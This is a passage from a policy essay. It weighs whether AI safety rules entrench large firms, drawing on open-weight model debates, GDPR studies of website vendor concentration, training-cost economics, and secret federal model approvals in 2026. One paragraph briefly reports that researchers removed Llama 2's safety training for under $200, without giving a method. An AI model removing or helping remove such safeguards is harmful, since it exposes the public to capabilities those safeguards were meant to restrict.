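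Then he qualified this: "Maybe open source is actually terrible. I don't know." He couldn't tell whether AI companies would sell a commodity, behave like utilities or dominate their market as Standard Oil once did, and he argued against ambitious rules because of this uncertainty. He gave the interview before he joined OpenAI, which keeps its best models closed.

Open weights give their users some independence. A hospital that runs an open model on its own computers doesn't have to worry that the supplier will raise the price or cut it off. But the hospital can't train a better model itself, so to get one it depends on some company with thousands of chips continuing to give models away, and that company could stop at any time.

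Safety advocates reply that nobody can recall a model's weights after release. If a researcher discovers that a published model can help design a pathogen, the developer can only ask people to delete their copies. Users can also remove a model's safeguards. In 2023 Gade and colleagues undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200, and the model kept its general abilities.

Ball's argument about path dependence can be used against him. He wants to wait before passing laws because a bad law is hard to undo, but a legislature can at least repeal one, while Meta can't take back a model that thousands of people have downloaded. Ball could answer that concentrated power may also be permanent. If a company becomes rich enough to control the government, voters won't be able to fix the mistake by legalising open models.

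How much each danger matters depends on the model. Releasing one that can break into hospital networks might do lasting harm, unlike releasing one that writes passable essays. The four-month gap may help, because companies with access to the best closed models have some time to find and repair flaws before an open model can exploit them. Helen Toner's suggested precautions for the most advanced open models would use that time and leave most open models alone.

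But someone would have to decide which models need the precautions, which brings back the problems of licensing. An American rule would also do little to restrict foreign developers. Under a strict law, Meta might keep a model private while Americans went on downloading Chinese ones.

### What happened after Europe's data protection law

The best evidence on regulation and concentration comes from outside AI. The European Union began enforcing its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which restricts how organisations use personal data, in May 2018. In *Privacy & Market Concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg compared the outside companies that more than 27,000 popular websites used before and after enforcement began, for services such as advertising, hosting and audience measurement.

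A week after enforcement began, the average number of these vendors per site had fallen by about 15 percent for users in the EU, from 14.4 to 12.4. Websites were more likely to keep the biggest vendors, and concentration rose by 17 percent. Johnson and colleagues measured concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of the companies' market shares. Ten companies with 10 percent each score 1,000, and five with 20 percent each score 2,000. A 17 percent rise would take the first market to 1,170, which is noticeable but far from a monopoly. Most of the increase came from vendors that use personal data, especially those owned by Google and Facebook.

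The overall effect faded by the end of 2018 but persisted among advertising vendors, the group regulators watched most closely. Quoting the 17 percent figure as the GDPR's lasting effect on the whole market therefore overstates the evidence.

Other studies found different effects. *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR (In-)Effectiveness* (2023), a systematic review, cites research showing that the technology giants gained share in advertising and analytics while smaller firms became less able to compete. In mobile apps, however, *Before and after GDPR* (2021) found no sign that the law had changed the distribution of trackers, though a few companies already dominated that market. Janssen and colleagues reported in 2022 that about a third of the apps on Google's store disappeared after the law took effect, and that the number of new apps fell by half. The fall in new apps is more worrying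 for start-ups, because studies of existing companies leave out any that were never founded.

The GDPR also created business for newcomers. *Privacy Policies and Consent Management Platforms* (2024) examined the companies that supply websites with tools for asking permission to use data. Fewer than 20 were active before the law, and one, Iubenda, served more than 40 percent of the websites that used such a tool. New competitors quickly eroded its lead. AI audit rules might create a similar market for compliance tools, so small developers could buy what large ones build for themselves.

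The comparison with AI has limits. The GDPR applies to almost any organisation that handles Europeans' personal data, whereas the main frontier safety laws apply to a handful of companies. And the 17 percent rise occurred because websites dropped vendors, not because small vendors had spent all their money on lawyers. The closest equivalent in AI would be a bank buying an AI tool from Google rather than from a start-up because it worries about legal trouble.

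Laws on the use of AI could protect the largest firms. Ball and Ramakrishnan discuss a Texas bill from 2025, HB 1709, which would have required risk plans and impact assessments from developers, distributors and many business users. They thought it could have applied to a company that merely advertised a job on social media. SB 53 puts no such duties on customers, so the European evidence is a much stronger argument against a law like HB 1709 than against SB 53.

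### Concentration without regulation

The frontier of AI was concentrated before any American safety law applied to it. Ball and Ramakrishnan counted only five to ten American firms there in July 2025, six months before SB 53 took effect. The cost of training explains much of this. A model that costs $1 billion to train costs $10 per customer for a company with 100 million customers, but $1,000 per customer for a company with a million. The bigger company can charge less and still have more money left for the next model. If AI systems take over more of the research, the company with the best model will also have the best automated researchers. A $5 million audit is a small obstacle compared with these advantages.

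This argument shows that an absence of rules won't keep the industry open, but it doesn't show that safety rules would open it, since audits don't make chips cheaper. Antitrust cases, or rules that make it easy for customers to switch suppliers, would deal with concentration more directly. Scale is also not an absolute barrier. Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023 and it soon competed with the leaders, though few founders have as much money as Musk.

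Secret approvals also give an advantage to companies with political access. Anthropic and OpenAI both regained the freedom to sell their best models in the summer of 2026, while the standard for approval was still unpublished. Both companies have lobbyists in Washington and executives who can get a meeting at the White House. Kristian Stout of ICLE had warned in June that reviews under Trump's order could become "a bottleneck only the best-capitalized incumbents can navigate".

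Stout's precedents were the Clipper Chip, a 1990s plan for encryption hardware that the government could unlock, and the export controls on encryption from the same period. The Clipper Chip is a weak example of a rule that protects incumbents, because hardly anyone bought it and the government soon dropped it. The export controls lasted longer and are a closer parallel, since companies needed government permission to sell their strongest products abroad.

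Donations may also buy access. Pigman reported that Brockman and his wife gave $25 million to Trump's political funds in 2025, which put them among the largest recent donors. Most start-ups couldn't afford a similar gift. Nobody has shown that the money affected how officials treated OpenAI, but outsiders can't rule it out while the criteria are secret.

Libertarians who worry about entrenchment should therefore compare a proposed statute with what officials already do without one. A start-up that has never trained a model with more than 10^26 operations could read the FRONTIER Act and know that it had no obligations under it. Under Trump's June order, the same start-up might have to ask the National Security Agency whether its model was covered, because the test is classified.
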